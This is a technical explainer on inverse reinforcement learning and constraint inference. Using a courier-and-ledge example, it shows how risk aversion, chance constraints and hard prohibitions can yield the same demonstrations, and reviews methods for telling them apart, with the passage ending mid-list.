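# Telling risk-averse demonstrators apart from constraint-following ones

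## Three explanations for avoiding a danger

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a learner works out how to behave by watching a demonstrator, either a person or another agent, do a task. Much of what a demonstrator knows is visible in what they avoid. For example, a driver hangs back from a lorry, or a forklift operator takes the long way round a loading bay. The learner sees the avoidance but not the reason for it. The demonstrator may dislike risk, may keep the probability of harm under some limit, or may obey an outright prohibition. These reasons can produce identical behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another, so a learner that infers the wrong one can reproduce every demonstration and still act badly somewhere new.

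In a simple example, a courier has two routes to a customer. The short route runs along a ledge and takes 10 minutes, with a 2% chance of a fall that adds 100 minutes. The long route takes 14 minutes and has no danger. The short route takes 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 12 minutes on average, so a courier who cared only about average time would choose it. This courier takes the long route every day, and the learner has to infer why.

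### The decision process and two inverse problems

The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process. It has states (the depot, the ledge, the foot of the drop, the customer's door), actions (step onto the ledge, take the long path) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action. The ledge leads to the door 98% of the time and to the foot of the drop 2% of the time. Each state and action also has a reward, or equivalently a cost, which is the reward with its sign flipped and is measured here in minutes. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy assigns each state an action, or probabilities over actions. A demonstration is a record of the states and actions that the demonstrator's policy produced.

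Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a decision process and a policy and looks for a reward function under which that policy is optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. For example, if a commuter always drives the slower coast road, an IRL method might infer a reward for scenery. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces this formulation to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, and the underlying idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control systems. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell intended IRL for modelling how humans and animals learn and for supplying a reward that an artificial agent can then pursue.

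Constraint inference holds the reward fixed and looks for limits instead. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. If drivers who want to arrive quickly never exceed 100 km/h on a certain road, the learner infers a speed limit. They define a constraint as a set of forbidden state-action pairs, which can rule out a state, an action, or any pair with a given feature.

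Neither method can assume perfect demonstrators. A common noise model is Boltzmann choice, in which better actions are more likely but none is certain. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, make the probability of a course of action proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. Suppose each expected minute lowers that exponent by 0.5. A courier with no special reason to avoid the ledge then takes the long path 27% of the time, by choosing badly. One such trip is therefore weak evidence that the courier has a special reason to avoid the ledge, but without such a reason, five in a row would happen only about once in 700 runs of five.

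### The three explanations in symbols

Z is the total cost of a task, which is uncertain because the courier may or may not fall. E[Z] is the ordinary average of Z.

**Risk aversion.** The demonstrator minimises a risk measure of the total cost:

minimise ρ(Z)

A risk measure ρ is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number. The mean is a risk measure, and a demonstrator who uses it is risk-neutral. A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the mean cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) points out that CVaR at α = 1 is the mean. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of ledge trips consists of the 2% that end in a fall and take 110 minutes, and another 8% that take 10 minutes. Their mean is 30 minutes. The long path always takes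 14 minutes, so a courier who uses this measure chooses the long path.

**A chance constraint.** The demonstrator minimises the ordinary average cost, but only among policies that keep harm unlikely enough:

minimise E[Z] subject to P(harm) ≤ ψ

With ψ = 0.01, the ledge is forbidden because its 2% risk exceeds the 1% limit. McPherson and colleagues apply the limit to each step, so no single action may lead into a dangerous state x with probability above ψ(x). A limit per task would instead cover the whole trip. The two limits are equivalent here because the courier crosses the ledge in one step, but on a path with fifty risky steps, the per-step limit would allow a much higher total risk.

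**A prohibition.** The demonstrator minimises the ordinary average cost and never enters a forbidden state or takes a forbidden action:

minimise E[Z] subject to (s, a) ∉ C at every step

Here s and a are the current state and action, and C is the forbidden set. If C contains the ledge, the courier takes the long path whatever the probability of falling.

A rule can forbid either an outcome or a place. Setting ψ = 0 in a chance constraint forbids the fall itself, and so rules out every action that could lead to it. A rule against being on the ledge would still hold if a railing made falling impossible. Scobee and Sastry concede that once transitions are random, it is less obvious what happens when an agent enters a forbidden state by chance, and that more than one interpretation is possible.

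All three couriers take the long path today. If that path took 35 minutes, the risk-averse courier would walk the ledge, because 30 is less than 35, while the other two would still avoid it.

### Why ordinary IRL leaves no room for the question

Ordinary IRL assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator with no hidden constraints, so when the courier takes the long path, the learner can only adjust the cost of a fall. If it raises that cost from 100 minutes to anything above 200, the ledge averages more than 14 minutes, which makes the long path optimal and the fit perfect. But the higher cost could reflect a strong dislike of falls, risk aversion, or a rule, and the fitted reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) similarly criticizes these models for capturing the demonstrator's attitude to risk only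 indirectly, through the reward, and argues for separate parameters for the task and the attitude to risk.

A cleverer reward function generally will not solve this, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some reward function makes that policy optimal, so ordinary IRL can always explain a demonstrator of this kind. The difficulty arises when the reward has to rank all policies in the order the demonstrator would. Skalse and Abate argue that this is the more useful requirement, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the exact optimum and has to choose among imperfect policies.

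Skalse and Abate's example of risk aversion is a preference for a reliable reward of 5 over a 50% chance of 11, which averages 5.5. Economists model such a preference by passing the total reward through a concave function, one that flattens out as the total grows, and then taking the average. Skalse and Abate prove that no second reward function, also defined step by step on states and actions, can produce that transformed total when the discount factor (the weight on each next step's reward relative to the present one) is at least 0.5. Any second reward whose totals rank all trajectories in the same order as the first can only rescale and shift those totals, which leaves a risk-neutral agent risk-neutral. They also prove that, outside degenerate cases, no single reward reproduces the ranking given by "maximise one reward, provided another reaches a threshold", the form that a limit on harm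 takes.

The theorem about risk covers all conceivable trajectories, so it does not rule out a reward that works in one particular environment. If the environment is small and its choices branch without looping back, someone who knows the layout can tailor a reward that produces the risk-averse behaviour there. The inflated penalty for a fall in the courier's problem is a reward of this kind. Skalse and Abate object that such a reward need not produce the same behaviour in a different environment, which is where anyone would want to use it.

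### Two literatures that grew up apart

Two groups of researchers gave the demonstrator something beyond a reward, and they did so almost independently.

Risk-sensitive IRL in its present form dates from 2017. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues replaced the expected cost with an unknown risk measure from the "coherent" family, which obeys four axioms of sensible risk assessment. The same year, in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar used a gradient-based method to recover the parameters of an agent's risk preferences, and tried it on a grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers. Neuroeconomics researchers had earlier fitted simpler risk models to the choices people made in brain scanners.

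A year later, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) posed the general problem of finding an unknown constraint that several tasks share. Roboticists had already extracted particular kinds of geometric constraint from demonstrations. The paper's key inference is that if a near-optimal demonstrator passed up a trajectory that scores better on the task's objective, that trajectory must break a constraint.

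Applying this step to the courier would misidentify a risk-averse courier as one following a rule. The ledge is better on average and the courier avoided it, so we would infer that the ledge is forbidden. However, the method of Chou and colleagues assumes deterministic dynamics, where an action has only one possible result. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in such a world an agent's risk attitude, as they model it, doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so risk aversion can't be mistaken for a constraint. The mistake becomes possible when someone applies the same reasoning where outcomes depend on chance.

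In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) mentioned risk-sensitive IRL in one sentence, calling it "complementary to our work, which learns hard constraints". Treating the two separately is reasonable if one already knows which kind of demonstrator one is watching. McPherson and colleagues came closer to connecting them in 2021, when they added random transitions and chance constraints to constraint inference. They asked whether a risk-sensitive measure, or one based on prospect theory (a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities), might describe human experts better, and left the question to future work.

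The gap has not closed since. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) review two families of constraint-learning methods in the related-work section of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, but do not discuss risk-sensitive IRL. On the risk-sensitive side, Lazzati and Metelli cite constraint inference as a precedent for modelling a demonstrator with two parameters, but do not treat a constraint as an alternative explanation for the same cautious behaviour.

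The separation is odd because the two fields use the same mathematical tools. Majumdar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both start from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally satisfies. Both assume that the demonstration solves such a problem and then infer the unknown part of the problem, but they leave different parts unknown.

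### What the learner takes as known

Every one of these methods infers something by holding something else fixed.

| Work | Taken as known | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Dynamics; cost function, or the features that make it up | Risk measure, and cost weights if unknown |
| Chou and colleagues, 2018 | Cost function, dynamics, control limits, start and goal | Set of unsafe states or features |
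| Scobee and Sastry | Transition probabilities, reward | Forbidden states, actions and features |
| McPherson and colleagues | Transition probabilities, reward | Limit ψ per step for each state; forbidden actions |
| Lazzati and Metelli | Reward; dynamics, or the ability to sample from them | Utility function over total reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward (dynamics learned from the demonstrations) | Constraint |

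Researchers usually assume a fixed reward to make the problem solvable, because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). Chou and colleagues point out that if the learner treats a constraint as one more penalty in an unknown cost function, it can no longer distinguish moves the demonstrator made to escape the penalty from moves made to do the task better.

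However, any error in the learner's assumptions carries over into its answer. The courier's detour needs explaining only because the ledge averages 12 minutes and the long path 14. If a fall actually adds 250 minutes rather than 100, the ledge averages 15, and a risk-neutral courier would take the long path. A learner that assumes 100 will wrongly infer risk aversion or a rule. The same happens if a fall does add 100 minutes but its true chance is 5%, which also brings the ledge's average to 15.

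It also happens if the chance is 2% but the courier believes it is 5%. Majumdar and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the demonstrator knows what disturbances can occur but not necessarily how likely each one is. Their risk measure therefore reflects both dislike of risk and doubt about the odds. This makes it a more realistic model of a person, but a cautious fit could then come from either one.

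The learner can sometimes infer the reward from a setting without the danger. Scobee and Sastry fitted a reward to people walking across an empty floor, then used that reward to detect an obstacle from the paths people took when the obstacle was present. For the courier, this would mean watching some deliveries on a route with no ledge.

This suggests an order of work for making the inference. The first step is to write down the rival explanations, with the reward and dynamics they share. The second is to find the situations in which they predict the same behaviour, because no amount of data from those situations will separate them. The third is to fit each explanation to the demonstrations under its own assumptions and look for an observation on which the fitted versions disagree. The learner would act in situations without demonstrations only after these steps.

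## Where the three explanations predict the same behaviour

The courier takes the 14-minute safe path instead of the ledge, which takes 10 minutes but carries a 2% chance of losing another 100 minutes. The ledge would be 2 minutes faster on average, and each of the three explanations accounts for the courier's choice over a wide range of settings.

A risk-averse courier who uses CVaR at level α looks only at the worst fraction α of ledge trips. As long as α is at least 0.02, that fraction contains all the falls, which add 0.02 × 100 = 2 minutes to the average trip. Sharing those 2 minutes among a fraction α of the trips gives

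CVaR = 10 + 2/α (for α ≥ 0.02)

As α shrinks from 1, this rises from 12 and reaches 14, the length of the safe path, at α = 0.5. It reaches 110 at α = 0.02, where the worst fraction contains only falls, and stays there for any smaller α. So every α below 0.5 explains the detour, whether the courier is barely cautious or plans as if every trip along the ledge ended in a fall.

Any chance constraint with ψ below 0.02 also explains the detour, because the ledge would break the limit. So does a prohibition that covers the ledge. From here on, these two constraint-following couriers minimise only travel time, so they compare 10 minutes with 14, and only the limit or the rule accounts for the risk of a fall. If they also counted the 100 minutes for a fall, they would compare 12 with 14 and would still choose the ledge if the constraint allowed it.

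Another year of deliveries would not narrow these ranges, because the courier faces the same choice every morning and all these settings lead to the same route. The courier's mistakes might narrow them. Suppose the courier follows a Boltzmann choice rule based on its own valuation of each route, with each minute lowering the exponent by 0.5 as before. A courier with α = 0.45 would then take the ledge on 44% of days, and one with α = 0.1 on about one day in 3,000. A learner that assumes this noise model can use the frequency of mistakes to infer the value, in minutes, that the courier assigns to a ledge trip, but not why the courier assigns that value.

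### Three ways to value the ledge at 30 minutes

Suppose the learner has somehow found that the courier values the ledge at 30 minutes. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives this figure. But a risk-neutral courier who prices a fall at 1,000 minutes, perhaps because broken bones matter more than lost time, also gets 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30. So does a risk-neutral courier who counts only the 100 minutes but believes that a fall is ten times likelier than it is: 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30. All three are doing the same multiplication with the brackets in different places:

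0.02 × (100 / 0.1) = (0.02 / 0.1) × 100 = 20

CVaR and the mistaken belief match because every coherent risk measure, CVaR included, equals the worst expected cost over some set of distorted probabilities. Singh and colleagues build their method on this theorem. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the distortion can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten. In the worst case, the probability of the fall gets the full increase, from 2% to 20%. The risk-averse courier and the misinformed one therefore do the same calculation, although only the misinformed one would return to the ledge after seeing accident records.

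A large penalty can predict a different choice from CVaR, because a penalty has no upper limit. When a gamble has only two outcomes and the penalty stays at ten times the delay, this happens only if the probability p of the bad outcome exceeds α. Suppose the chance of a fall is 30% and the safe path takes 150 minutes. The worst tenth of ledge trips contains only falls, so CVaR is 110 minutes and the risk-averse courier takes the ledge. The courier who counts a fall as a 1,000-minute delay gets 10 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 310 and takes the safe path. The misinformed courier also takes the ledge, because the believed chance of a fall can't exceed 100%, which gives an expected time of 110 minutes.

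As long as p stays below α, a learner that knows neither the cost of a fall nor the courier's attitude to risk can only find the product of the two. Singh and colleagues meet this problem when they leave both the cost function and the risk measure unknown. Each distorted probability then appears in their conditions for an optimal action only multiplied by a cost weight, and their method puts bounds on these products. They can sometimes separate the two factors approximately, because the probabilities and the scaled weights each add up to one. That would not help with the ledge, because the cost of a fall arises only when there is a fall, so no observation shows its weight separately from its probability.

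### A limit acts like a price, but the price moves with the task

A courier with a limit on the chance of a fall puts no price on falling. Within a single task, though, the courier behaves much as if there were a price, and the standard method for solving constrained problems shows why. It moves the limit into the objective with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

minimise travel time + λ × (P(fall) − ψ)

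The solver starts with λ at zero, finds the best policy for that λ, and measures how likely a fall is under that policy. It raises λ if the probability exceeds ψ and lowers it, though never past zero, if the probability is below ψ. Kim, Swamy and colleagues run a loop of this kind in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) every time their learner tries a candidate constraint.

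On the ledge, λ is measured in minutes per fall. It has to be at least 200 to keep the courier on the long path, as does the inflated penalty that ordinary IRL would infer. A courier who obeys a limit will therefore walk the same route as one who has no limit but counts each fall as 250 minutes.

The explanations stop predicting the same behaviour when the task changes. If the safe path takes 60 minutes, the detour adds 50 minutes instead of 4, and the penalty for a fall that keeps the courier off the ledge rises to at least 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 minutes, although the courier's limit is the same as before. Someone who really did treat a fall as 1,000 lost minutes would still count the ledge as 30 minutes and would now take it. If the safe path took 9 minutes, the limit would have no effect and the corresponding penalty would be zero.

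If the limit covers the whole policy, averaged over many deliveries, the courier can save time by mixing routes. With ψ = 0.01, the courier can toss a coin each morning and take the ledge on heads, which brings the chance of a fall to exactly 1% per delivery and cuts the average travel time from 14 minutes to 12. A courier with such a limit would not take the long path every day unless ψ were zero. The claim that every ψ below 0.02 explains the detour therefore holds for a courier who insists on a fixed route, or for a per-step limit like that of McPherson and colleagues, which applies to each action however rarely the courier takes it.

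Mixing also shows that a limit and its matching penalty can allow different behaviour. For the coin-tossing courier the matching penalty is exactly 200, which makes both routes come to 14 minutes. A courier with that penalty and no limit would be indifferent between the routes, and might take the ledge every day. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give a simpler example in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses between two actions worth 0 and 1, and may take the better one at most three quarters of the time. The matching penalty is 1, which makes both actions worth 0, so every policy becomes optimal, including those that break the limit. They prove that the match becomes exact once the agent's objective includes a strictly convex regulariser. The usual choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour and leads to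 Boltzmann-like choices.

### The extremes

Risk aversion can also come close to a prohibition. A coherent risk measure takes the worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope, and the widest envelope contains every distribution over the outcomes. A courier with that envelope treats any possible fall as certain. The ledge takes 10 minutes, so if a fall adds 100, the courier counts the ledge as 110 minutes. The courier still takes it when the safe path needs 150, so extreme risk aversion alone does not amount to a prohibition.

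If a fall counts as 100,000 minutes of delay, or about ten weeks, the same courier avoids the ledge in any realistic delivery, even if the chance of falling is one in a billion, and so in practice behaves like the courier with ψ = 0. The large penalty isn't enough by itself either. For a risk-neutral courier, the same penalty adds only a tenth of a minute to a path with a one-in-a-million risk, so the courier still takes it. All three couriers take the ledge at the opposite extreme of their respective settings: α = 1, ψ at 0.02 or more, and an empty forbidden set.

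The worst-case courier avoids the ledge because of the possible fall, whereas a constraint-following courier may avoid it because the ledge itself is prohibited. Demonstrations don't distinguish these reasons either. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, compare an agent that must stay out of a set of failure states with one that must also stay out of every state from which failure is inevitable. They count failure as inevitable if the worst possible disturbance would cause it whatever the agent did. The two agents have the same optimal policies, because an agent that never fails can't have entered a state from which failure was inevitable, and an agent that avoids the larger set also avoids the failure states within it.

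The ledge belongs to the larger set by that definition, because any courier could slip on it. "Never fall" and "never step on the ledge" therefore produce the same deliveries as long as the ledge stays slippery. A learner that infers the second rule has combined the courier's rule against falling with the fact that the ledge is slippery.

Even someone who knows that the courier follows a prohibition can't tell from the long path whether it covers this ledge, all ledges, or every street except the ones the courier uses. Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only on states the demonstrator never visits, the demonstrations can't distinguish them. In their account, methods that learn from one task often forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls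 constraint learning "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a common response, which is to look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. This convention is sensible, but it is an assumption about demonstrators. If a courier avoids all ledges on principle, a learner using this convention would see someone with a rule about one of them.

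### What an active constraint hides

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the ambiguity in the opposite case, where the learner knows the constraint and has to infer the reward. Earlier researchers had shown that, without constraints and with an entropy bonus, a learner with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy can recover the reward except for potential shaping, a family of adjustments to the reward that cancel out over a whole trajectory and so never affect which policy is best. The rest is recoverable because the demonstrator is noisy, and how often it picks the worse action shows how much worse that action is.

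This breaks down when a constraint is active, meaning that the demonstrator is right at the limit. In the paper's example, an agent with an entropy bonus chooses between action a₁, worth 0, and action a₂, worth 2. Without a constraint, it would choose a₂ about 88% of the time. The constraint is μ(a₂) ≤ 3/4, where μ(a₂) is the share of choices that go to a₂, so the agent chooses a₂ 75% of the time. A learner that ignores the constraint infers from these three-to-one odds that a₂ is worth about 1.1 (ln 3) more than a₁, when the true difference is 2. A learner that accounts for the constraint can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, since even a difference of 20 would produce 75%.

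They prove that this holds generally. Whenever a constraint is active, adding a positive multiple of its cost to the reward leaves the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. More demonstrations don't help, because the result assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. If a rule keeps the courier off the ledge, a bonus for quick deliveries changes nothing, however much the courier wants the money.

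A learner that doesn't know whether a constraint exists has a harder problem. The 75% figure fits an unconstrained agent for whom a₂ is worth 1.1 more, and also fits any agent with a larger difference and a 75% cap. The first learner has absorbed the constraint's multiplier, the missing 0.9 in the example, into the reward. Removing the cap therefore moves the demonstrator to 88%, while that learner stays at 75%.

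Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measured the effect of this ambiguity in a simulated grid of 36 cells. Two cells carried a reward, and the demonstrator could spend only about 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. The learners received the demonstrator's exact visiting frequencies, so there was no sampling error. One learner ignored the limits and could set a reward for every cell. Measured by the demonstrator's objective, it fell short by only 0.01 while the limits applied, but by 0.59 after the experimenters lifted them. A second learner could also set a reward for every cell but was given the limits, and it fell short by 0.0017 after the change. A third was given the limits and could place rewards only along the edge of the grid, where the true ones were. It recovered the reward almost perfectly. In this experiment, resolving the ambiguity took outside information about where rewards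 could be.

### When constraint inference is ordinary IRL

If a limit acts like a penalty within one task, a learner might as well look for the penalty directly. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this works under one main condition. They start from Kim and colleagues' formulation of constraint inference as a game with three nested parts. The outermost part proposes a constraint function c, which assigns a number to each state and action, and looks for a c whose total is higher for a reward-maximising policy than for the demonstrator. The middle part sets the multiplier λ, and the innermost part finds the policy that maximises the reward minus λc.

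λ is redundant if the set of candidate constraint functions is closed under positive scaling, so that if it contains c it also contains 2c and c/10. The courier's penalty for a fall is the same whether c assigns the fall a value of 1 and λ is 250, or c assigns it 250 and λ is 1. The proof compares the three-part game with a two-part game that fixes λ at 1. The optimal value of the three-part game is at least as good, because λ = 1 is one of its options, and no better, because every λc is already a candidate in the two-part game. The remaining problem is to find a function that makes the demonstrator optimal once the learner subtracts it from the reward, which is IRL with part of the reward known in advance.

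The theorem requires a set of constraint functions that is closed under scaling, which rules out some natural choices. It doesn't cover a method that labels states as forbidden or allowed, because yes-or-no labels don't scale. Kim and colleagues' guarantees on safety and performance require a bounded set, but a set closed under scaling is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues reply that those guarantees rarely apply when a deep neural network represents the constraint.

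They tested the idea on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of certain positions. Plain IRL broke the constraints less often than an established three-part method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. With some added techniques to stabilise training, it also collected more reward before the first violation. Because the two methods trained the policy with different algorithms, they accept that they can't conclude IRL is always better. Still, in these tasks, treating the demonstrator as someone with an extra penalty in their reward worked at least as well as treating them as someone with a constraint, so we can't tell from successful imitation which description is true.

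Qadri and colleagues note that the reduction covers one task at a time. When Kim and colleagues learn from several tasks, they fit one shared constraint but give each task its own multiplier, which they say is why running IRL on the pooled data would not be enough. For example, the coin-tossing courier's penalty is exactly 200 minutes per fall when the safe path takes 14 minutes and exactly 2,500 when it takes 60, so no single penalty fits both sets of deliveries. A courier who never takes the ledge is easier to fit because any penalty above 2,500 covers both tasks, though a longer detour could require a higher one. Hugessen and colleagues likewise say that applying their learned constraint to a new task requires finding a new multiplier.

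In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that folding the constraint into the reward, as a correction to it, lowers their upper bound on the number of samples a learner needs. The bound is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, which comes to 10,000 when γ is 0.99. It is smaller because the learner no longer has to estimate whether each action the demonstrator avoided would have earned more reward than the one the demonstrator chose. They also show that a change in the rewards or the dynamics can cancel the correction. For example, a learner that has settled on a penalty of 250 minutes per fall stays off the ledge when the safe path takes 14 minutes, but when the safe path takes 60, it walks the ledge, which it values at 15.

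## Fitting a deterministic prohibition

If the courier is following a rule, the learner has to infer what the rule forbids from permitted trips alone. Most methods compare those trips with better ones the courier could have made but didn't. This comparison can also lead the learner to mistake a cautious courier for one following a rule.

The courier also keeps two metres from the edge where the long path bends around a drop. No rule requires this safety margin, and cutting the corner would save a few seconds. A learner that infers only prohibitions still has to account for the margin.

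### Cheaper trips the courier didn't make

Chou and colleagues start with a demonstration, its cost and a model of which movements are possible. They then generate other trajectories that have the same start and end, respect the known limits and cost less. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere.

There are usually infinitely many lower-cost trajectories, so the method samples them with a technique called hit-and-run. Hit-and-run starts from one lower-cost trajectory, alters it in a random direction by a random distance that keeps it within the lower-cost set, and repeats. After many repetitions, the samples cover the set evenly.

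The next step divides the space into cells and labels each cell 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). The labels along a demonstration must add up to 0, and those along any faster trajectory must add up to at least 1. A solver then searches for labels that meet these conditions. In a deterministic model the courier never falls, so the ledge trip takes 10 minutes, compared with 14 for the demonstrated trip. The ledge trip passes through the depot, the ledge and the door. The courier visits the depot and the door every day, so the unsafe cell must be the ledge.

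If the ledge spans two cells, either or both could be unsafe. To find which cells are guaranteed unsafe, the method sets each cell to safe in turn and checks whether the solver can still find a solution. If it can't, that cell must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues also learn more from each sample by changing only one point of a demonstration at a time, so that only one cell can be the unsafe one.

They counted the labelings that remained possible in a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped obstacle, out of about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone left 256, and adding the better-scoring trajectories left three. No task could separate those three, because every better-scoring trajectory through one of two uncertain cells also passed through the other.

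Chou and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited demonstrations, a state can be guaranteed unsafe only if it lies within one time step's movement of the forbidden region's boundary, because a trajectory that goes deeper may already have broken the constraint on the way in. Applied to the courier's margin, the method would label the outer edge of the strip as forbidden, where a stumble is least dangerous, and leave the drop itself uncertain.

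Allowing for imperfect demonstrators changes this. In a test with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from one to zero. The ledge would still be certainly unsafe, because it takes 10 minutes rather than 14. But cutting the corner might save only 4 seconds in 14 minutes, so its probability of being unsafe would be only about 5%. The learner would then mostly attribute the margin to sloppy walking.

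Later work replaces the sampling with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) uses the fact that no small allowed change to an optimal trajectory lowers its cost, and that a constraint can affect the trajectory only where it touches it. If the courier's path bends where the known cost favours a straight line, an unknown constraint must touch the path there. The learner therefore puts the boundary of the forbidden region exactly where the courier walked, two metres from the edge. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also uses these conditions and still assumes deterministic dynamics.

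### Adding one prohibition at a time

When several forbidden sets fit the same trips, Chou and colleagues choose among them using a scoring function the user supplies. Scobee and Sastry object that this doesn't specify which function to use, and rank constraints by likelihood instead.

Their baseline is a Boltzmann model of a demonstrator with no constraints. A prohibition deletes some trajectories and scales up the rest. If the deleted ones had a total probability of p, the likelihood of N demonstrations rises by a factor of

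(1 / (1 − p))^N

The best prohibition is therefore the one that deletes the most probability without deleting any demonstration.

If the learner could choose any set, it would forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by considering only single states, actions and features as candidates, and adding one at a time. In each round, the algorithm calculates the share of the model's trips that would include each candidate, adds the one with the largest share, and updates the model. This greedy approach can fall short of the best combination of the same size, but it removes at least 63% as much probability.

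The algorithm stops when another prohibition would barely improve the fit. It measures fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed distribution of trips and the model's, which doesn't grow with the number of trips. A prohibition that deletes a fraction p of the model's remaining probability lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p). Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, so a prohibition must delete at least 9.5% of the remaining probability.

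A low threshold or a small sample produces false prohibitions. If a permitted state appears in 10% of trips, there is a 35% chance that ten demonstrations will all miss it, and the algorithm may then forbid it. With a hundred demonstrations, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. In simulations on a 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry found fewer false prohibitions with more demonstrations and with higher thresholds. The algorithm also missed a real prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would have moved that way even if it were allowed.

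### Ten trips that avoid the ledge

Suppose we add several safe routes, so that the baseline model predicts that 30% of trips cross the ledge, down from 73% with the original two routes. The probability that ten trips all avoid the ledge is then 0.7^10, or 0.028. If the ledge is forbidden, the probability is 1, so the prohibition makes the demonstrations about 35 times as likely. The log-likelihood gain per trip is −ln(0.7), or 0.36, so the prohibition easily passes the threshold.

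But this compares the prohibition only with a courier who doesn't mind risk. Under a risk-averse model, the courier might take the ledge on 3% of trips. The probability of ten trips without it is then 0.97^10, or 0.74, so the likelihood ratio favors the prohibition by only 1.36 to 1. Getting back to 35 to 1 would take 117 trips without the ledge. If the learner can also lower α, the courier's CVaR level, it could bring the 3% down further, which would reduce the ratio again.

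The stopping rule gives the same result. The risk-averse model gives −ln(0.97), or about 0.03, which is below the threshold. If Scobee and Sastry's algorithm had started from that model, it would have stopped without forbidding the ledge. Its output therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which is usually risk-neutral.

However, a single trip along the ledge would rule out the prohibition, because the algorithm never discards a demonstration. Scobee and Sastry list this as a limitation, since real demonstrators sometimes break their own rules.

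In their obstacle test, with 16 volunteers on a floor divided into one-foot squares, the algorithm found the obstacle but didn't mark every square of it, because the squares it had already forbidden made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three squares that weren't part of the obstacle. The baseline came from the empty floor, so it contained no information about how much room people leave around an obstacle. If people habitually leave a foot or two, the algorithm can record that only as more forbidden squares.

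### Forbidding a place and forbidding an outcome

The courier's rule might be "never step on the ledge" or "never fall". In a deterministic world, a rule against an outcome, such as falling, also covers the steps that lead to it. Scobee and Sastry treat a forbidden state as one with no available actions. They then forbid every action that is certain to lead there, and repeat until there are no more actions to forbid. Stepping on the ledge leads to a fall only 2% of the time, so this procedure would not forbid it.

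For random outcomes, they suggest assuming that the demonstrations leave out any trip that broke the constraint. Then forbidding the foot of the drop deletes only the trips that end in a fall, which are 2% of the 30% that cross the ledge, or 0.6% of all trips. In the model, 29.6% of the remaining trips still cross the ledge, and ten trips that avoid it become only 1.06 times as likely. Forbidding the ledge deletes the full 30%. This will always make the ten trips more likely than forbidding the foot of the drop does, because every fall starts on the ledge. A courier whose real rule is never to risk a fall would therefore appear to have a rule about a place.

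A learner can express the difference using features. If its list of features includes "within a metre of an unfenced drop", it can forbid that instead of the ledge. The prohibition would then lapse if someone built a railing, and would extend to ledges the courier has never seen. Chou and colleagues' method can also learn a constraint on features, but someone has to think of the right feature first.

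### Why several tasks rule out broad prohibitions

Kim and colleagues explain why learning from one task tends to produce a prohibition that is too broad. An entropy bonus makes the reward-maximising policies used for comparison visit every reachable state at least occasionally. The learner can therefore always distinguish these policies from the demonstrator more clearly by forbidding another state that the demonstrator didn't visit.

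Their remedy is to look for one constraint that several tasks share:

1. Keep only the candidate constraints under which the demonstrations for every task are safe.
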